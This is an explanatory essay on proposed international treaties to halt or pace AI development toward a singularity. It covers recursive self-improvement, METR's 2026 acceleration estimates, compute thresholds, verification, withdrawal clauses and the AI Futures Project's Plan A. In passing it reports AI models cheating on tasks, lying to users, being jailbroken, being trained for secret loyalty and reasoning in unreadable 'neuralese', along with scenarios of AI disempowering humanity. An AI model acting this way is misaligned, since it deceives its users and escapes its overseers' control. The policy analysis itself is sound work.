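# Global treaties to control a technological singularity: the case for and against, and whether they could work

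## What a singularity is and what a treaty could do about it

A technological singularity is a hypothesised period of AI-driven technological change too fast for people to predict or control. In the usual account, it would begin with a feedback loop in which AI systems become good enough at research to produce better AI systems, which then do the same. Many people who take the idea seriously expect this loop to lead to superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than the best humans at all cognitive tasks.

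Some people want states to prevent or slow a singularity by treaty, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, has drafted one. Others expect a treaty to fail, or to do harm if it succeeded. The United States and China, where companies build the most capable AI systems, have so far only held a dialogue.

### Good, Vinge and the argument from competition

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and former Bletchley Park codebreaker, set out the core argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, and thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the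 last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

A machine better than people at everything would also be better at designing machines, but Good's premises don't establish how large each improvement would be or how long it would take. They are consistent with both an intelligence explosion and slow progress. Good also changed his mind about whether to welcome such a machine. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. In autobiographical notes from 1998, he suggested replacing "survival" with "extinction", because he thought international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover by machines.

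Competition is also central to *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the essay that made the word "singularity" popular. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used the word for the point at which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He expected greater-than-human intelligence to be created between 2005 and 2030, and considered several routes to it besides AI, including closer links between people and computers. He also wrote that if no singularity were coming, hardware improvements would level off because people could not automate the design work needed to sustain them.

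Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He argued that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was deeply afraid of it, because each advance in automation brings such economic and military advantage that banning it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He thought competition would also undermine safeguards, since rules strict enough to make a machine safe would make it less able, and competitors would favour the unrestricted version.

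Vinge's objection is strong against a law that one country adopts alone. Under a treaty, each state holds back on condition that the others do, and it loses less by holding back if its rivals do the same. The objection then applies to the extent that a state could cheat without the others noticing or being able to respond. Vinge left some room for policy, comparing the singularity to an avalanche that small things can trigger. He wrote that people "have the freedom to establish initial conditions", though it may not be clear which nudge is the right one.

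### How the loop works, and what could slow it

Recursive self-improvement is the name for AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three stages:

1. More capable AI supplies more research labour. It writes code, proposes ideas and runs experiments.
2. More labour raises total research effort, which also depends on computing power for the experiments.
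3. More effort yields better methods, and so more capable AI.

A loop of this kind runs away only if each turn makes the next one faster even when the stock of chips stays fixed. In a simple growth model of this condition, let *A* be the quality of AI methods. Better AI raises research effort in proportion to *A*^λ. But the easy discoveries run out, so each further percentage gain takes effort in proportion to *A*^β. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β). When λ is larger than β, growth speeds up. For example, if the difference is 0.5, every quadrupling of *A* doubles the growth rate. When the two are equal, growth is steady. When λ is smaller, progress slows down unless somebody adds more chips, even if AI does all the research.

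Limited computing power is the most obvious brake, because it holds λ down. Researchers test ideas by training models, and a thousand AI researchers would still have to share the same chips. Some experiments, such as a month-long training run, also take just as long however fast the researcher thinks. Davidson suggests that some of the best new methods may only work at larger scales of training, so finding them would require ever bigger runs.

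Chips are also the part of the loop that outsiders have the best chance of counting, so many treaty proposals limit them, often using one of two units. The first is FLOP (floating-point operations), which measures training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It suits limits on a single training run. The second is the H100-equivalent, which suits limits on what a country or company owns. It is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of that speed would perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days. Neither unit measures capability directly. Developers can do more under the same limit every year because of algorithmic progress, meaning better methods and data that give the same capability for less compute.

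### Where things stood in late 2026

The most direct evidence on whether the loop has started is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic is the American company that makes the Claude models. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small METR team spent eleven weeks studying internal data about released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees.

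METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Lorica, and adding models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

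There are other reasons for caution besides the wide range. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so the published case is weaker than the one METR saw. Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, found that progress clearly accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI warned that there may not have been the same gain on tasks whose answers are hard to check, and METR's estimate has the same limitation.

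Mowshowitz points out that the data from Anthropic's public models alone could be explained as a single jump, with the pace of progress otherwise unchanged, but that this explanation doesn't hold once the unreleased models are included. This matters for treaties because a foreign government that followed product launches could easily have missed what was happening.

A doubling of the pace of AI progress implies a much larger increase in research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, estimates that increase in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Capability depends on both methods and training compute. If each contributed half of past growth and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double overall growth. Cotra allows for a range of two to three. She then assumes that research labour and compute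 for experiments matter equally. With that compute unchanged, labour must rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, Cotra settles on a very uncertain tenfold increase. Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold.

These numbers suggest that AI already does a great deal of research work at Anthropic, but also that other constraints slow progress, since perhaps ten times the labour has produced only twice the progress. Davidson thinks the doubling rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power would cancel any gain from extra labour. It does not rule out a shortage that limits progress later. METR saw no obvious bottleneck over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

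Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect AI that can replace a company's whole human research staff to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. Davidson agrees that full automation of AI research is closer than it seemed, but thinks the question of a runaway "could go either way". Even without one, Davidson expects automation to make progress two to three times faster, and doubts society can handle that.

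Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. One way to meet it is to make as much progress in one year as two years would bring at the baseline pace, with automated research plausibly responsible for a substantial part. On 10 November 2026, the company announced in an amended prospectus for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current models. One day earlier, it had judged with some uncertainty that its newest released model did not meet the threshold.

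The policy allows for expected as well as observed acceleration, with good reason, because by the time benchmarks show a faster trend, the research behind it is already over. But outsiders cannot check the forecast. Anthropic has not said which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. There is also disagreement about whether it has already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic had plausibly done so by 15 July, although Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking it had not. If people with access to internal records cannot agree whether a company has passed a threshold, negotiators should not expect a treaty clause built on the same measure to settle arguments between rival states.

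Anthropic's policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but states that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". A treaty is one way for states to deal with that problem.

### What a treaty is

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains most of the general rules for treaties, and even states that are not parties to it, such as the United States, accept many of those rules as customary international law.

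A treaty binds only the states that agree to it, so one without the United States or China would not cover some of the largest AI projects. Signing a treaty usually signals that a state intends to join. The state is bound once it ratifies the treaty, a formal act that follows approval at home. In the United States, the president needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present to ratify a treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997. A treaty that started now and took as long would enter into force years after the date that Lifland and colleagues forecast for automated AI research. Governments can make political agreements faster, but these lack the same legal force.

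A treaty's obligations fall on governments, which have to pass and apply their own laws to bind a company such as Anthropic. Other parties then need verification, meaning ways to check compliance, which can include declarations, satellite images and on-site inspectors. Enforcement is what parties do to prevent, punish or reverse a violation. There is no world police force to do this. The United Nations Security Council can impose sanctions, but the United States and China are permanent members and can each veto action against themselves. The other parties are mostly left to apply pressure, impose their own sanctions, or suspend their own obligations after a serious breach.

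States can usually withdraw from a treaty, too. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. In an AI treaty, the notice period would matter a great deal because of breakout time, which is how long a violator needs to get from starting to cheat to an advantage that others cannot undo. If a state's breakout time is two months, three months' notice gives its rivals little useful warning, particularly if the state has prepared in secret.

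### What a treaty on AI could aim at

The term "AI treaty" can refer to a halt, pacing or joint steering. A halt would ban any advance in AI capability until developers meet stated safety conditions. Pacing would let capability grow, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up, perhaps through a ceiling on training compute that rises by agreement. Under joint steering, states would decide together how to develop the most powerful systems and who controls and benefits from them, perhaps through common rules or a shared project. These aims can overlap, and a halt could be the first stage of either of the others, but inspectors would have to check different things under each. They could treat any frontier training run as evidence that a halt had been breached, whereas pacing would require them to work out how large a run was and what it produced.

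The first binding international treaty on AI is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which concerns AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union were among the early signatories. Parties agree to protect privacy and equality, provide remedies to people whom AI systems harm, and assess risks. They must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or ban. The convention does not cover national defence, parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security, and it largely exempts research on systems not yet available for use. It sets no limit on training compute or capability, and none of its provisions is written to prevent a state from building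 superintelligence in a laboratory.

There are five positions on whether states should go further. Some people would halt superintelligence by treaty. Others would slow development and share control of it. A third group would set limits at home first and sign only what states can verify. A fourth would rely on a technological lead and deterrence, and a fifth rejects a treaty as unnecessary or dangerous in itself. These groups disagree about what earlier agreements achieved, whether the United States and China have an interest in joining, whether others could detect secret development, and whether anyone could stop it.

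## The case for a treaty that halts superintelligence

People who want a halt argue that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, that humanity would not get a second chance after a failure, and that a country that stopped alone would only let the next one take the lead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out this argument and contains the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty.

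### The argument

Their argument starts from alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Developers build a modern AI system through an automated training process that adjusts billions or trillions of numbers until the system performs well, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can set the system's goals by hand, or read the numbers well enough to predict what it will do in unfamiliar circumstances. Developers have also failed at easier problems. Users can still trick models into producing material that developers try to block, and models sometimes cheat on tasks or lie to the people using them.

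This evidence shows that developers have imperfect control over present systems. Scher and colleagues do not try to settle whether a far more capable system would disempower humanity. They argue that success in controlling one is far from guaranteed, and that this is enough to justify a halt when failure might be final. Humanity could probably survive disasters that people might cause with AI, such as an engineered pandemic, but nobody could correct the mistake if an AI system permanently disempowered humanity. They also see no safe way to wait and stop just short of the danger, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

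Supporters of a halt argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, because the nuclear industry and others take strict precautions against disasters that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. A rough calculation supports the comparison. American regulators use a guideline of about one in 10,000 per year for damage to a reactor's core. A 10% risk spread evenly over a century is about one in 1,000 per year, ten times higher, for an accident that would kill everyone. However, the 10% figure comes from asking people what they think, whereas engineers can estimate a reactor's risk from the failure rates of its pumps and valves.

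Finally, advocates of a halt argue that competition means an agreement has to cover every country. Vinge thought this kind of competition made a singularity unavoidable. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if only those two countries stopped, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the American lead over China at around seven months.

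### What the surveys asked

Much of the support for the 10% figure comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked about the worst outcomes in four ways:

| What respondents gave a probability for | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, assuming that AI able to outperform people at every task will exist | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
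| Future AI advances causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same outcome, caused by people's inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same outcome from AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. "Around 10%" is therefore a fair summary of the answers, though on most questions the typical respondent said 5% and a very worried minority raised the average.

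The answers also depended on the wording. Extinction from losing control of AI cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, because the first is one form of the second. Yet the group asked about losing control gave higher figures. Grace and colleagues warn that AI researchers have no known skill at forecasting, and that framing effects like these make even the averages unreliable. Only 15% of the people they contacted took part, which is normal for a survey of this size but means the sample may be skewed.

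Respondents did not generally want a slowdown either. Grace and colleagues asked which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming any change in pace would affect all projects equally. About 35% chose a slower pace and 38% a faster one. The assumption removes the fear of falling behind a rival, so the question is close to asking about a treaty. Opinion may have shifted since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, though the two surveys may not be comparable.

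Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, sees a more than 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade (Slashdot, *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'*, 2026). Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026).

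Experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance at 99%, with the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. Its survey found that many AI experts have had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety, which is a reason to discount some confident dismissals of the risk. But people may also study the risk because they already think it is high, so agreement among safety researchers is weaker evidence than it looks.

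### The October 2025 statement

In May 2023, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, launched a more demanding one, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The statement had 71,390 signatures by July 2026, including 5,000 from a parallel petition.

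The signatories named in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon. The Future of Life Institute also released an American poll in which 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That does not follow, because a person can want regulation and still want the United States to develop superintelligence first.

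The statement attracted such a broad coalition partly because it leaves so much open. It does not specify who would judge whether scientists agree, or how the prohibition would be enforced. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The draft agreement sets out what a prohibition would involve in practice.

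### Who would run the agreement

Proposals for such a treaty go back at least to 2023, when Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil suggested one built around a global cap on training compute. Scher and colleagues keep the cap and add controls on chips and research.

The draft would put an executive council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. Both would have to agree to its decisions. A technical body under a director-general would do the daily work, and in an emergency the director-general could immediately change a threshold for up to 30 days.

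*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), would create a different council, with 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. It would take most decisions by majority vote. This would give smaller countries more say but also let them outvote the two states whose participation matters most. Scher and colleagues accept giving countries unequal say because they think an agreement has to reflect which countries hold power.

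### What developers could still do

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system against that definition, so the working rules use training compute and chips instead:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with less than 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve, and developers may use only listed methods |
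| Training with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Owning a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Owners must keep it at a declared and monitored site |

These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the limit, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models that exceeded the limit. Companies could keep running those models but could not retrain them on a large scale.

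Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need, and because better methods let developers do more within any fixed limit over time. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 without exceeding the limit after about 15 months.

The limit on clusters backs up the limit on training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, more than almost any hobbyist would spend. They could perform 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use to a violator. But at the speed used in the earlier example, a large data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass 10^24 in about seven hours. The draft leaves such sites in place, so the agreement depends on inspectors knowing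 what the chips are doing. Scher and colleagues considered having the chips destroyed and the factories closed, which might raise a violator's breakout time to a decade or more. They decided against it because they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI.

Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit and move it into a declared site. They would then update a chip register every 90 days. Private owners could keep their chips, though some would have to move them and use them remotely. Exporters could normally sell chips under supervision to other parties to the agreement, but usually not to countries outside it. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the council's consent even between parties, because a country could buy the machines, leave the agreement, and go on making chips for years. The chip rules would also give states a reason to join, since only parties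 could lawfully buy chips.

### Disputes, amendments and withdrawal

A government that suspected another of cheating could demand an explanation, and the other would have five days to give one. The council could also order an inspection of a suspected site, with access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in any one country. But the council acts only by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory or an official finding that it had broken the agreement. In the book's version, a 15-member council could order inspections by majority vote. Scher and colleagues rely more on the two powers watching each other with their own intelligence services, and the draft permits force as a last resort.

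The council could amend the agreement without the consent of the other parties, who could only make recommendations. It would have to call a review conference every three years. A government wanting to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, before leaving, hand over or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. That requirement goes well beyond ordinary withdrawal clauses, and a government determined to build superintelligence might refuse to comply. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its nuclear programme despite sanctions.

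The draft comes with a possible rollout in six stages:

1. The United States and China make a joint declaration on responsible AI, promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips.
2. They set up secure channels, exchange confidential information about important systems each year, and announce large training runs in advance.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways to check compliance.
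4. The full agreement takes effect and other countries join.
5. Researchers and governments use the time to work on alignment, unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power.
6. Developers build superintelligence once those problems have solutions.

A gradual approach makes sense politically, and the present dialogue between Washington and Beijing could be part of its first stage, but it conflicts with the rest of the argument. Scher and colleagues warn that the longer a halt is delayed, the more chips spread around the world and the better the methods for using them become. They want the halt in place before AI can automate AI research, and there may not be time for years of confidence-building first.

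### The ban on research

Banning research looks like the hardest part of the draft to carry out, because researchers can work on ideas with little equipment and much of the relevant knowledge is already public. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that a halt cannot work without it, because developers would keep getting more capability out of the compute they are allowed. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold. A new approach that did not need specialised chips could escape the agreement altogether.

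The draft treaty would restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Work on specific applications, such as diagnosing disease, would remain legal. National agencies would explain the rules to researchers and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to work in restricted fields.

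Scher and colleagues think governments could manage this because few people have the necessary skills. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. As precedents, they cite a 1946 American law that made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, and the United States' treatment of much cryptography as a military export until 1996. They say such precedents show only that governments can adopt these rules, not that the rules will work. Cryptography is an awkward example because strong encryption spread around the world anyway.

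Even an imperfect ban on research could delay superintelligence. Most researchers obey the law, and an illegal field would lose its journals, conferences and investors. If the ban cut the yearly improvement in methods from threefold to 1.3-fold, a developer would need about five years, instead of 15 months, to match DeepSeek-R1 within the training limit. But a few people with ordinary computers might still develop an alternative kind of AI without anyone noticing.

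Counting human researchers is also becoming less useful. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI systems already do a great deal of research there, and the draft would let companies keep running the models they have. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft, it was not clear that existing models could speed up AI research by much. They warned that once models could, an agreement would have to control how people used them as well as how they trained them, which would require more invasive monitoring. METR's evidence suggests that models in at least one company have probably reached that point, so an agreement signed now would need stricter rules on use than the 2025 draft contains.

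### The costs its authors concede

Scher and colleagues accept that a halt would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. The United States would lose its technological lead, and inspectors might leak sensitive information. Officials could also abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers, although Scher and colleagues think the present race carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule. If a company built an aligned superintelligence, one to ten people might control it.

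They also concede that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to accept such a deal, and that a secret project might defeat it. Leaders might then have to choose between trusting a failing agreement and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves.

### How a halt would end

Scher and colleagues want the restrictions to last until it is safe to lift them, possibly for decades. They leave the details open but suggest conditions such as a record of solving alignment problems over several years, expert consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse.

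Finke looked for models in earlier agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris climate agreement, and found that none specified what achievements would end it. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied state could leave. For AI, Finke distinguishes conditions for raising a compute limit from conditions for ending the agreement. Finke grades the options on how well they track the real risk, how easily parties can verify them, how much sovereignty they leave to states, and whether they have precedents.

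Governments could agree to lift a treaty's limits after a fixed period, which is easy to verify, but the end of that period would not show whether AI had become safe. Progress in safety research and in society's ability to cope would be a better guide but harder to verify, and governments could argue endlessly about whether there had been enough. Finke describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to defeat a model's safeguards, and none could make it produce harmful output in all ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Governments that relied on the first result would have lifted the limits too soon.

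Finke proposes postponing the decision. The limits would apply for five years, during which a new international organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments could not agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke chose four months because that is the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, so parties could respond if an outsider began to catch up.

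This plan might attract more governments, but it favours the less cautious ones. If the agreement expires unless everyone agrees to extend it, a state that wants to resume development can end it by refusing. The draft by Scher and colleagues has no end date, which favours any council member that wants to keep the limits.

Resuming development could also cause an abrupt jump in AI capabilities. Finke assumes a cap on compute but no ban on research. If methods kept improving threefold a year, the same compute would be 243 times as effective after five years. The cap would probably slow that improvement by leaving researchers less compute for experiments, but governments would still need to raise the limit in small steps, as Finke proposes.

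### How much depends on the estimate of risk

The case for a halt depends on both the size of the risk and how much an agreement would reduce it. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10% without an agreement and 2% if a halt lasts long enough. If the halt has an even chance of lasting, and a failed halt changes nothing, the agreement lowers the risk by four percentage points. If a failed halt instead leaves a reckless secret project in the lead and raises the risk to 15%, the agreement lowers the risk by only one and a half points. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why someone who fears extinction might still oppose a treaty that is easy to break.

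Scher and colleagues hope that a halt will also appeal to people who are not worried about alignment. Someone concerned only about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons has reason to support limits on training. But that person mainly wants to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, and might prefer to let a few closely guarded developers continue rather than stop them all. The draft treaty would also do little about models whose weights have already been published, since nobody can recall them.

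The fear of war is a better argument for an agreement between the United States and China. If either country expects the other's AI to undermine its nuclear deterrent, it may be tempted to strike first, even if both are confident that their own systems will obey them. Inspections, equal limits and advance notice of large training runs could all reduce that temptation. The fear of war is a weaker reason to stop all progress for decades, and it is a reason against using force on foreign data centres, which could start a war.

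The point about stopping alone applies to any restraint that requires a country to give up an advantage, so it does not depend on the risk of extinction. A high estimate of that risk matters most for the ban on research, a training limit below existing models, and the use of force against countries that never joined. A government that put the risk at 1% could reasonably refuse all three and still support the first two stages of the rollout.

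## The case for a treaty that slows development and shares control

Some people who fear an uncontrolled intelligence explosion still oppose an indefinite halt, because they expect any agreement between rivals to break down eventually. They would rather use the time an agreement gives them to develop AI slowly and openly, and to spread control among many companies and countries. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) is the fullest version of this view.

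The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit that studies the future of AI, partly by writing detailed scenarios. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, an online discussion of the plan, lists six authors, including Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland, Brendan Halstead and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher.

The AI Futures Project presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. American leaders make only good decisions, while other governments follow their own interests and cheat when it benefits them. The story can show that the parts of the plan fit together, but it isn't evidence that governments would adopt them. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in their write-up of a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, report that the project puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5% to 20%.

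### Why a decade and not longer

The argument against waiting longer is that an agreement might not last. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an unofficial guide by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, points out that the START agreements on American and Russian nuclear weapons held for a few decades before the last one expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If an AI agreement collapsed after decades in which nobody had made AI safer, the race would start again.

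A long halt would also give countries that cheat time to catch up. A country that hid about 1.5% of its chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion with them, according to the paper's calculations. But chips and methods would keep improving everywhere. Work that now takes a data centre the size of a city might eventually need only the equipment of a university department, and inspectors could not find every machine of that size. Governments could slow this progress, but stopping it might take authoritarian controls or a slowdown in economic progress generally. Alexander adds that delay has its own drawback, since advanced AI might help prevent nuclear war or engineered pandemics.

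Of these dangers, the Plan A team worries most about the deal collapsing. In the comments on Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (2026), one member put the chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously weaken by 2040 at about 50%, and the chance that a covert project would match top human experts by then without being caught at only about 10%.

If those odds are right, the state of the world when the deal ends matters as much as what happens while it lasts. Supporters of a halt can use this point too, because a halt that failed in 2040 would leave AI roughly as capable as when the halt began, whereas Plan A would leave far more computing power and AI as capable as the best human experts. In the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement, one of the plan's authors wrote that a full shutdown "might even be better than Plan A". The choice between the two depends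 on how long a deal would last, and on whether more capable AI would help researchers make the next generation safe.

### From chip factories to audited data centres

Plan A starts with new chips. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. The two governments would order those companies to sell only to licensed customers, and each would send inspectors to check.

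They would then look for the chips that already exist. Most are in huge data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces, and officials could trace many of the others through sales records. By the paper's estimate, this would account for about 98.5% of existing chips.

Owners would next have to move their chips to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", where auditors from the other country could inspect the monitoring equipment. Astral Codex Ten estimates this equipment would take one to two years to get ready. According to Rodriguez and Cox, it would initially cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. Each country would still regulate its own companies, but the others could see what was happening there.

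The schedule is a weak point because the deal takes effect around 2030 in the story, whereas Lifland and his colleagues now expect automated AI research in 2027. Governments would have to start building the equipment before agreeing on a treaty, or accept a crude temporary deal until the equipment was ready.

### Publishing the research

Audits would show where the chips are and what kind of work they do. The proposal also includes "total research transparency" so that outsiders can judge whether that work is safe. AI companies would publish their training code, model designs and experimental results, and outsiders could run the same experiments as the companies' own staff. Companies would keep customer data and model weights secret. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copied them could run it. Kokotajlo told Axios (*First look*) that companies should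 be open about "everything but the model weights".

A METR researcher explains the appeal of making AI companies' research public on the blog Planned Obsolescence. When METR assessed the risks at several AI companies, it had to justify each question in advance, so it could check for dangers it already suspected but was unlikely to discover others. Company lawyers reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss everything it had learned. If the research were public, outside scientists could decide for themselves what was relevant. Rules could also be less precise, because researchers at rival companies would have the knowledge and the motive to point out a breach. A company would also find it much harder to train a model to be secretly loyal to the company's owners.

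Plan A also uses publication to share control. If nobody can keep a better method secret, companies in other countries can catch up with the leaders, and no single company or government ends up with the only powerful AI. But the leading companies would lose enormously valuable intellectual property, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The METR researcher calls this "a very tall order" and expects a more limited system of outside audits.

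This openness is almost the opposite of the research ban in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement shared their worry about a method that needs only modest hardware, and proposed making it a crime to spread such knowledge. One of the authors replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe, but that stricter rules might be worthwhile if they had political support.

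Another participant pointed out that secrecy might not solve the problem either. If American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of an efficient method and could use it in secret, although secrecy would at least keep it from everyone else. Plan A partly answers this by arguing that companies would have less reason to look for such methods if they could not keep the profits. That should slow the search, but university researchers have reasons other than profit to publish.

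### A rising ceiling, then a pause

In the early 2030s, the two governments would let AI advance again, up to a capability limit that both would raise at the same time and by the same amount. Existing companies would train the models in monitored data centres and sell access to the models worldwide. Other countries would follow the rules in return for data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth.

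Under the proposal, most of the improvement during this period would come from more computing power, while regulators held back new methods. The rationale is that this is safer because a developer with plenty of chips can use very large models that reason in readable language. A developer short of chips would have more reason to adopt "neuralese", in which a model reasons in strings of numbers that people can't read.

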